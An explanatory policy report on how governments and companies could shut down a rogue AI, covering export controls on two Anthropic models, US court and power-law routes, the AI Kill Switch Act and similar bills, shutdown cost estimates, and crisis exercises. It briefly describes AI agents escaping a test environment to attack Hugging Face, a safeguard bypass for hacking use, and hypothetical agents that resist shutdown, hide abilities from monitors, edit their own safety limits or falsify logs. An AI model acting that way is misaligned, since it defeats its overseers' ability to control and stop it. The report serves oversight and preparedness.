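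Export controls have already taken an AI model offline. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic that its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, fell under the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). The government wanted to keep foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was reportedly concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for hacking.

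Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality. It announced this the same day, AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports. A government order can therefore stop a leading model within a day if the developer complies. Businesses that had built the models into their own software also faced interruptions. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by July 1 the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access, but the company still did not know the reason for the controls.

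The case is weaker evidence about a rogue AI, because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed the order, and nobody suggested that copies were running elsewhere. The order concerned who could use the models, so it would not obviously apply to an agent that an American company ran for its own use.

Governments do not always stop using a system when they order themselves to. After a dispute over military uses of Claude in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software immediately. More than 100,000 people on top-secret government networks reportedly kept using it, according to SAN's *Feds defend xAI data center’s noisy turbines, citing national security*.

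### Data centers and electricity

No American statute is written for shutting down a data center because of the software it runs. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to a rogue AI. If private companies won't act, the realistic route is therefore through the courts.

Under federal court rules, a judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. Federal law lets the Attorney General ask for such orders to stop ongoing fraud. The Justice Department did this in 2011 against the Coreflood botnet, and a judge let the government replace the botnet's control servers and send infected computers a command to stop running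 the malicious software.

Investigators can also get a warrant, by telephone if necessary, to search for and seize servers used in a crime. To compel help from third parties, such as a building's owner, the government can use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders work. Its limits are uncertain. In February 2016 a judge used it to order Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the dispute was still unresolved 41 days later, when the FBI got into the phone another way.

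Courts already hear requests to stop data centers for environmental reasons. In May 2026, a Minnesota court temporarily blocked construction of a large site intended for Google, according to *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026). The same month, in a lawsuit filed in April, the NAACP asked a court to stop the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus data centers, saying the turbines have no permits. The Justice Department opposed the case on national security grounds, and SAN reports that Mississippi's governor also asked the court to protect the site. A judge considering an order against a rogue AI might likewise find the government divided over whether the data center is dangerous or essential.

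Federal electricity law is poorly suited to cutting off a rogue AI's power. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power companies to generate, connect and deliver electricity in an emergency, which is almost the opposite of cutting a customer off. Section 215A allows emergency orders for up to 15 days at a time to protect the grid from a cyberattack or physical attack, once the President has declared a grid security emergency. It could apply if the AI was attacking the grid. If the AI was robbing hospitals, that would not count as a grid security emergency, however much harm it did. Even a lawful power cut might take days to shut the AI down, because of the backup power on site.

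### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known American proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

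The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of the law taking effect and every year after that. Personal, academic and other noncommercial uses are exempt.

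Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. When setting these rules, it would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

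Any of four events outside testing would count as a "covered incident":

- The system, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
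- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

DHS can order a proportionate response once the Secretary has consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that an incident has occurred. The company must carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where it can. DHS then verifies that the company has complied.

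The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system.

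The bill's exemption for testing might have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to others. DHS could argue that the exemption did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could specify that the exemption ends when a system reaches anything outside the test.

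### Other proposals and their prospects

| Proposal | What it would do | Who could order a shutdown | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a shutdown capability and allow emergency orders | DHS | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to install a shutdown capability | No new government power; the company decides | Blocked from fast-track passage on September 16 |
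| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write standards for identifying, monitoring and revoking access for AI agents | Nobody | Introduced |
| UK amendment NC12 | Allow regulations for shutting down data centers and AI systems | Secretary of State | Not yet considered on June 3 |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Rand Paul objected, so senators never voted on the bill. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

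The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, covers steps that come before a forced shutdown. According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), its standards would help organizations see which agents are on their networks, who built them and who runs them. This could shorten the search for the source of an attack, which took nine days in the Hugging Face case.

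In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones each proposed an amendment. Sobel's, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), had 11 other sponsors, including Conservatives. It would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" when an AI system contributes to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk. Data centers would need shutdown equipment and a secure line to the minister, and would have to hold regular exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the measures or order compensation. But the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

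The American bills expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu wants his passed by then, but if it fails, he can reintroduce it in the next Congress as a member of the Democratic leadership. Democrats won control of both chambers in November's elections, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any of these bills would still need Republican support, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

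AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted measures that might slow the AI industry and prefers a voluntary accord he signed with technology executives in September. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI legislation but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

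### The arguments over the bills

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions, such as moving money or controlling transport, and sometimes resist human intervention, so developers should be able to stop them and the government should have a clear process for ordering a shutdown. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature because AI systems do not yet take over computers and become impossible to shut down. Giella reports that he would rather require monitoring. Monitoring would help, but developers also need to be able to shut systems down. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff had an alert but let the test continue, and the company's full shutdown later took ten days. A rule requiring developers to practice a complete shutdown could be useful well before an AI is impossible to stop.

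Paul objects that a broad requirement would cover ordinary products. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill largely avoids this problem with its cost and revenue thresholds. People who depend on a large model would still be at risk, since shutting it down to stop a rogue agent could also disable a hospital's software. Slowing the model would do less damage, as would moving customers to an earlier version if that version doesn't have the same fault.

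Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill answers the first question and much of the second, but the objection about when its use would be justified remains strong. Pursuing an unintended goal could describe an ordinary software fault as well as a dangerous escape. A government that disliked a company could call such a fault an incident, and the company would have to obey the order while it appealed. The requirement to report every order to Congress gives some protection. Raising the threshold to a credible risk of serious harm would give more, and would also let DHS act before the harm occurred, whereas the emergency power now begins only after an incident.

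IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that when a vendor has built an AI model into a customer's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology has the authority to stop it. A contract can settle this beforehand, as long as both know how to reach each other in an emergency.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to Lieu's bill, which requires a working shutdown mechanism and lets DHS inspect it. But the mechanism works only on systems the company controls, and the bill has no procedure for closing a building, disconnecting a network or cutting electricity. Sobel's amendment comes closer to answering the criticism because it would require equipment, communications and practice at the data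 centers.

### When the operator refuses

In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized firm's agent attacks hundreds of organizations from leased space in a data center. To see how these powers would work together, suppose the site is in Virginia, investigators have traced the attacks there, and the firm refuses to stop the agent because it trusts its own logs, which have been falsified.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help even if it were law, because the firm would be unlikely to meet the threshold of earning $500 million from the system. The model's developer might meet it but couldn't switch this agent off. Sobel's amendment might miss a similar case in Britain, because it covers AI systems available to many people or to essential services, and this firm uses its agent privately.

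The fastest way to disconnect the firm may not need an order. Hosting contracts often let the building's owner suspend a tenant that endangers others, so the owner could cut the firm off within hours of a convincing call from the FBI. If the owner feared a lawsuit, a court order would protect it. The table lists the orders officials could seek. The times are rough estimates counted from when the evidence is ready, and investigators could easily need days to prepare it.

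| Order | Who must comply | Likely time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant to seize the servers | The firm and the building's owner | Hours to 2 days | Showing probable cause of a crime |
| Temporary restraining order | The firm, and the owner if the order names it | 1 to 3 days | The firm may disobey or appeal |
| All Writs Act order to disconnect the servers | The building's owner | 1 to 3 days, or weeks if the owner objects | Uncertain limits on what a court can demand |
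| Court orders to cut network links | Every provider that serves the firm | Several days | One missed provider leaves a path open |
| Order to cut grid power | The utility | Weeks, then a day or more of backup power | No clear legal basis |
| Presidential order under section 706 | Network operators | Unknown | Requires a proclaimed threat of war |

A seizure warrant looks like the best first choice because it removes the machines and preserves the evidence. But American computer-crime law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at the firm told the agent to break in. Intent would be much easier to show if the firm refused to stop the agent after a clear warning. The payments that the agent disguises as consulting fees could also support a restraining order under the fraud law. Officials should request the warrant and the restraining order together,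 and ask the judge to name the building's owner so that federal marshals don't depend on the firm to let them in.

If the intrusions doubled every three and a half days, they would grow by about half during two days in court, and responders could probably manage that increase. They would grow more than 3,000-fold during a dispute as long as the one with Apple, if the agent could find enough victims.

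## Estimates of what a shutdown costs

A judge or minister deciding whether a disconnection is proportionate needs some idea of the harm it would cause. Several organizations publish estimates for internet shutdowns, but their methods can give results that differ by a factor of ten or more. Most of these estimates count only money, but the worst effects of a shutdown may be on people who need an ambulance.

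### How the estimates are made

The simplest method assumes that a shutdown stops the digital part of the economy. *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a Brookings Institution paper, multiplies a country's GDP by the fraction of the year it spent offline and by the digital economy's share of GDP. It then adds 1.54 times the result to account for losses in the rest of the economy. The 1.54 comes from a 2009 estimate of how many other jobs each internet job supports.

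West calls his totals conservative because they leave out lost taxes, lower productivity and damage to business confidence. But they could be too high, since the formula assumes that the digital sector stops completely and that people never make the purchases they postponed.

The *Cost of Shutdown Tool* from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, automates this method and produces what NetBlocks calls "rough estimates". For the largest economies, it raises the digital share by 10 percent for each year since the original figures came out. Over ten years, that rule alone would multiply an estimate by 2.6.

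Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a report for Facebook, estimates that a shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, and a poorly connected one $0.6 million. The estimates are based on studies of how much economies grow when people use more data. Because those studies measured effects over years, Deloitte warns that its figures may be an upper bound for very short cuts. It expects long or repeated cuts to cost much more.

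Governments often shut down the internet during unrest, and unrest also harms the economy. The NetLoss calculator, described by the Internet Society (2025), is meant to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the unrest. It first predicts the length of shutdowns from a country's conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. It then estimates how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment change with the predicted length. This method works only if elections and past shutdowns affect the economy solely by making new shutdowns more likely, which is doubtful.

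NetLoss also gives far smaller figures than West's formula. In the Internet Society's example, a ten-day shutdown in India costs $83 million, or 0.03 percent of the country's output over those days. West's formula, with the 5.6 percent digital share he uses for India, would give about 14 percent, nearly 500 times as much. One reason is that NetLoss multiplies its result by the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional. It would therefore give a lower cost for the same ten-day shutdown if India had also blocked more individual services that year.

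Another approach is to compare sales or payments during a shutdown with what they would normally have been. This avoids guessing the size of the digital economy. But the result includes the effects of other events at the time, and it measures lost turnover, which is larger than lost income. A shop that fails to sell a $100 phone it bought for $80 has lost $20, and may still sell the phone next week.

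### Iran's losses in 2026

Iran's two long shutdowns in 2026 produced many kinds of cost estimates. In January, The National's *View from Tehran internet shutdown deepens economic pain as uncertainty drags on* (2026) reported NetBlocks' estimate of more than $37 million a day and a deputy minister's figure of up to $4.3 million.

Much of that gap may come from different definitions of the damage. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh, reports that the communications minister estimated daily damage of 500 billion tomans to the "core" of the digital economy and 5 trillion tomans including side effects. The smaller sum was worth about $3.8 million at January's official exchange rate, close to the deputy minister's figure. The larger sum was worth $38 million at the official rate and $32 million at the free-market rate, and it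 equals the widely quoted $35.7 million a day at 140,000 tomans to the dollar.

Factnameh estimates the cost at about $40 million a day, or 4 percent of Iran's daily GDP. The estimate assumes that the whole digital economy stopped, although domestic services kept working for much of the second shutdown, and it applies no multiplier. Factnameh thinks indirect losses could be as large as direct ones but says nobody has the data to calculate them. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and total losses at up to $80 million, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*.

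Sales and payment records also show a steep fall. Online sales reportedly dropped by 80 percent in January. IntelliNews' *Iran's internet shutdown inflicts 60mn daily economic losses* cites internal data showing that payment processing volumes fell by 50 to 90 percent. The national card-payment network found a much smaller effect over the whole winter, which had 41 days of shutdown. Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026) reports a shortfall of 763 million transactions, worth $3.48 billion, against the expected trend. A more cautious calculation gave 246 million transactions and $1.13 billion. Over the 41 days, these estimates average $85 million and $28 million a day, but mass protests, a currency crisis and the start of a war that same winter may account for part of the shortfall.

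### The world total for 2025

Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that government shutdowns cost $19.7 billion worldwide that year. It counts 212 shutdowns in 28 countries and calculates their cost with the NetBlocks tool. Top10VPN reviews software that people buy to get around censorship, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Countries going offline account for less than half of the total, which also includes blocks on social media and severe slowdowns. Russia, which mainly used partial restrictions, accounts for $11.9 billion. One Russian measure let only the first 16 kilobytes of many foreign web pages load. Top10VPN treated this as a platform outage and estimated its cost at $3.73 billion, a figure it calls a "high-level approximation".

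Counts of shutdowns depend just as much on definitions. For 2024, Top10VPN counted 167 shutdowns in 28 countries, while the digital-rights group Access Now counted 296 in 54. Top10VPN includes only major shutdowns and merges similar ones that happen at the same time. It also stops counting a social media block after a year because it assumes people have moved to other platforms.

### One day and two weeks in a rich country

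Deloitte's example of a highly connected country has 60 million people and a GDP of $45,000 per person, or about $7.4 billion a day in total. Deloitte estimates that disconnecting it would cost $141 million a day, or 1.9 percent of output. West's formula, with the 6 percent digital share he uses for the United States, puts the loss at 15 percent of output.

| Method | One day | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|
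| Deloitte | $0.14 billion | $2.0 billion |
| West | $1.1 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Daily loss rising from Deloitte's rate to West's | $0.14 billion | $8.9 billion |

The two methods give estimates that differ eightfold. The digital share alone can change West's result more than threefold, because his figures for rich countries range from 3.4 percent for France to 12.4 percent for the United Kingdom. NetLoss would be a poor guide here because rich democracies almost never order national shutdowns, so its data can contain few comparable cases.

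Under both methods, a two-week shutdown costs exactly 14 times as much as a one-day shutdown. NetBlocks' totals for Iran also grow in proportion to the shutdown's length. Iran International reported a NetBlocks estimate of $1.8 billion after 48 days, and Motevalli, in *Iranian businesses buckle under strain of record internet shutdown*, reported one of more than $2.6 billion after more than 70 days. Both work out at about $37 million a day.

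Real losses probably don't grow so evenly. On the first day, people can put off purchases or use cash they already have, and shops can sell the goods they have in stock. After a week, shops may be unable to reorder stock and companies may miss payrolls. The last row of the table assumes that the daily loss rises steadily over the two weeks, which makes the total 63 times the first day's loss. Businesses that close for good add losses that continue after reconnection. The rise would eventually slow as companies found other ways to work and governments exempted the most important services, as Iran's government did.

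### Medical care, cash and concealed violence

When NetBlocks launched its tool, a director at its project partner, the Internet Society, acknowledged that the tool could not measure the harm shutdowns do to people. The best evidence of that harm comes from war zones and crackdowns, where it is hard to tell how much of it the shutdown itself caused.

In Gaza, phone and internet services failed for about 34 hours in late October 2023, as Israel expanded its ground offensive. The Palestine Red Crescent lost contact with its ambulance teams. Injured people could not call for help, so some crews drove toward the sound of explosions to find them. Three weeks later, during another blackout, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees halted aid deliveries because it could not coordinate its convoys. The war caused the injuries and much of the hunger, but the blackouts delayed the response to both.

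India cut phone lines as well as the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. The New York Times reported in October that, according to doctors there, at least a dozen patients had died because they could not call an ambulance or reach a hospital in time. Cancer patients who ordered medicine online could no longer do so. Roadblocks and a curfew also kept people from hospitals, so restoring the phones would not have prevented all of these deaths.

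In Ethiopia's Tigray region, about six million people had little or no phone, internet or banking service for most of the war from 2020 to 2022. Families could not withdraw their savings, and aid agencies ran short of cash to pay staff and buy fuel. The authorities also restricted food, medicine and electricity, and this blockade would have killed people even if every phone had worked, so nobody can say with confidence how many deaths the communications cut caused by itself.

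Shutdowns can also hide killings. Eritrean soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the Tigrayan city of Axum in November 2020, but Amnesty International published its findings only three months later, partly because the region was cut off. Motevalli reports that the January shutdown in Iran helped obscure a crackdown in which thousands of civilians died. A government could use a rogue AI as a pretext for a shutdown that hides killings, and people inside the country would have trouble proving that the emergency was false.

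Economic losses are just as hard to attribute. After the war of June 2025, Iran's communications minister blamed internet restrictions for about $170 million in losses in one month, according to Iran International's *Internet cuts cost Iran tech jobs and $170m in losses, minister says* (2025). He also said employment in the digital economy had fallen by 30 percent during the war, but airstrikes would have closed some businesses anyway. The owner of a Tehran clothing company told Motevalli that the 2026 shutdown had closed 80 to 90 percent of his marketing channels. Airstrikes had also taken his website down for several days by damaging the data center that hosted it.

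### Rogers and Optus: outages without a war

Accidental outages in rich countries are a closer comparison for an emergency disconnection, because nobody was bombing hospitals or blocking roads at the same time. But each outage affected only one company's customers, and the rest of the country stayed connected.

On July 8, 2022, an error during an upgrade overloaded the core network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies. More than 12 million customers lost service, and full recovery took about 26 hours. Debit card payments through Interac failed across the country, even for people who used other phone companies, because Interac relied on Rogers. Shops that could take only debit cards or cash had to turn some customers away. Rogers later gave customers credits worth about C$150 million, but that figure does not measure what the outage cost everyone else.

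Many Rogers customers also could not call 911. A mobile phone can normally make an emergency call through another company's network if it loses its own network's signal. But Rogers' towers kept transmitting after the core network failed, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete their calls.

The same thing happened in Australia on November 8, 2023, when Optus lost its network for much of the day. About 10 million people lost service, many businesses could not take card payments, and Melbourne's trains stopped for a time. The regulator found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency number. The cause is relevant to automatic defenses because about 90 routers disconnected themselves after a sudden change in routing information pushed them past a preset safety limit. Staff had to visit some sites to reconnect the routers.

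Optus had a smaller but deadlier failure on September 18, 2025. A faulty firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls in several states and territories for about 13 hours, but ordinary calls still worked. An independent review counted 455 failed emergency calls. Authorities linked several deaths to the outage, though police thought it probably had not contributed to one of them. Optus took most of the day to notice, partly because its network looked normal and staff did not pass on customers' complaints.

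A planned shutdown could avoid some of this harm. Engineers could block foreign traffic while keeping domestic calls and payments running. If they had to disable one mobile company's network, they could switch off its towers so that phones would use another company's. Switching off towers would not help if the shutdown order covered every company.

### When a certain cost is worth paying

A government would pay for a shutdown whether or not the threat was real. Let p be the probability that a dangerous campaign is under way, H the harm it would do, r the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown. In purely financial terms, the shutdown is worthwhile if p × r × H exceeds C, so p must be greater than C/(rH).

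The table shows how likely an AI campaign would have to be for a shutdown to be worth its cost. It assumes that the campaign would do $50 billion of damage to the country in the example and that the shutdown would prevent half of it.

| Length of shutdown | Minimum probability, Deloitte's cost | Minimum probability, West's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Two weeks | 8% | 63% |

Weak evidence could justify one day offline, but by West's estimate two weeks would be justified only if the government thought the threat more likely than not. These thresholds are too low if cheaper measures, such as suspending the agent's accounts, would prevent much of the same damage, because r should then include only the extra harm that the shutdown prevents. The calculation also leaves out deaths, which either the shutdown or the rogue AI could cause.

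Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a real campaign of this size happens once in ten years, and the detector always catches it but also raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over ten years there would be three or four false alarms for every real one, so each alarm would have about a 22 percent chance of being real. That chance would justify one day offline by either estimate, but two weeks only by Deloitte's. A government could therefore order a one-day cut and require new evidence before extending it. At West's rate, the false alarms would still cost about $4 billion a decade, and operators who had disconnected because of one might be slower to obey the next order.

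A shutdown also prevents less harm if it cuts off the people fighting the attack. Rogers' engineers depended on their own company's phones and internet, and their network management system ran over the network that had failed. They needed about 14 hours to reach the logs that showed what had gone wrong. If lost communications cut the share of harm prevented in the example from one-half to one-quarter, every threshold in the table would double. At West's rate, a two-week shutdown would then cost more than it saved even if the campaign were certain to be real. Backup phones on another network, radios and a separate connection to important equipment would cost very little by comparison, but responders need to have them before the shutdown begins.

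## Crisis exercises and cross-border coordination

It is harder to judge whether a shutdown is worth the harm it would cause when several governments must decide together within hours, without knowing who is attacking them. The closest evidence of how they would manage comes from exercises and from the channels that network operators and governments already use in smaller emergencies.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

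RAND ran one such exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour game, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

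In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

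The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so blaming the wrong party could prevent the response that was needed.

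Some measures made sense whoever was behind the attack. The players wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run they tried to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They asked which infrastructure to unplug first and, having no better guide, started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

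They also found that they lacked several things they would need:

- a way to trace and analyze an AI agent quickly, probably with help from AI companies
- a way to shut down particular systems together with the firms that make and run them, including foreign firms
- backups for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China for this kind of emergency

Players in one run added secure communications because the agents might have compromised the phone network. The players' ideas for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

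The four runs are good evidence of what experienced officials would ask for, but they can't show whether any of the measures would work, because nobody carried out the orders on real routers or power plants. The players were advising an American president, so the runs didn't test how the Chinese government or a foreign cloud company would respond. The researchers also wrote the scenario and supplied courses of action. One of them was Vermeer, whose technical paper had examined network shutdowns and electromagnetic pulses, so the overlap with his list doesn't independently support it.

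The game's timeline for attribution was also optimistic. Players received a confirmed answer after a week, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face, two American companies that were cooperating, took nine days to establish whose agents were responsible.

### Plans that stop at reporting

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), looked for the plans that the players said they needed. It found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and governments and developers did not agree on which warning signs to look for. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, and escalation procedures that developers practice regularly. Regular practice might have changed OpenAI's decision in June to let a flagged test continue. The study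 also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) proposes crisis playbooks for AI-driven cyberattacks and exercises that include autonomous agents. It draws on a roundtable of about 50 experts, who worried that private companies hold most AI expertise while under-resourced public agencies are responsible for crisis response. The organization's later report, *Converging Risks* (2026), recommends trusted channels between agencies and developers. Both reports offer options rather than tested plans.

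Official preparation has mostly produced reporting rules. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society's *ai security policy* points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. California generally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even the 24-hour deadline would be far too slow for a campaign that doubled every hour.

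The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two AI exercises with companies and foreign partners in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025, but the playbook deals mainly with voluntary information sharing. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), though the listing doesn't mean that anyone has rehearsed a response.

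Some incidents may be beyond any response plan. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and argues that only earlier investment in resilience can help with the impossible ones.

### How an urgent request travels

Suppose a hospital in Germany finds that an AI agent is attacking it from a server in Brazil. The hospital calls Germany's national incident response team, which contacts its Brazilian counterpart. The Brazilian team contacts the hosting company, which contacts the reseller renting the server. If each of these four handoffs takes three hours, the request to disconnect the server reaches the reseller after 12 hours. In that time, a campaign that doubled daily would have grown by about 40 percent, and one that doubled hourly would have grown about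 4,000-fold.

National teams can find each other through FIRST, an association of more than 700 incident response teams. But most national teams can only pass on warnings and advice, and the company that receives them decides what to do. The table lists the others who might have to act.

| Who | What they can do | How responders reach them | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet providers and exchange points | Filter or null-route traffic | Operations centers, PeeringDB contacts, private mailing lists | Checking that the caller and the threat are real |
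| Cloud companies | Suspend accounts and stop machines | Abuse desks and police portals | Large numbers of routine complaints |
| Submarine cable operators | Switch off their end of a cable | The company that runs the landing station | Several owners, often in different countries |
| Satellite operators | Block a terminal or an area | The company or the government that licenses it | Deciding which terminals responders need |
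| Root server operators | Stop or change DNS answers | Their own emergency contacts | Twelve independent organizations |

Cloud companies are probably the best to call first, because they have staff on duty at all hours and can stop an agent in many countries at once. Root server operators are the least useful to call, since an agent can store the addresses it needs.

Engineers who know each other can bypass most official channels. Security staff at large providers use private mailing lists that admit new members only when existing ones vouch for them. In the early 2000s the nonprofit Packet Clearing House set up a hotline that let engineers call another network by dialing its autonomous system number. But these calls traveled over the internet, so a wide shutdown could have cut them off too.

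A routing accident in 2008 gives a rough idea of how fast such contacts can work. Pakistan's government had ordered providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom's block leaked to networks around the world, which began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The company's Hong Kong transit provider withdrew the false routes two hours and 14 minutes after they appeared. The fault was obvious, one network could fix it, and everyone wanted YouTube back. A request to disconnect a paying customer because of a suspected rogue AI would probably take longer.

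An order to disconnect might come from an attacker, so a careful operator calls back on a known number or checks a cryptographic signature. Both checks work only if the two sides exchanged numbers or keys beforehand. These checks matter more when the attacker is an AI that can write a convincing email or imitate a colleague's voice. Translation software helps with ordinary messages, but a mistranslation of which block of addresses to cut could take the wrong network offline.

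Liability also encourages operators to wait. A provider may be sued for cutting off an innocent customer, but usually not for spending another day checking. Official legal requests are safer for the company but far slower. A 2013 review for President Obama found that foreign governments' requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average.

### The US-China channel and other official contacts

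The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, though the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

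A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They announced no major breakthrough, though according to the Chinese account they promised more cooperation on AI. Neither government appears to have reported using the channel.

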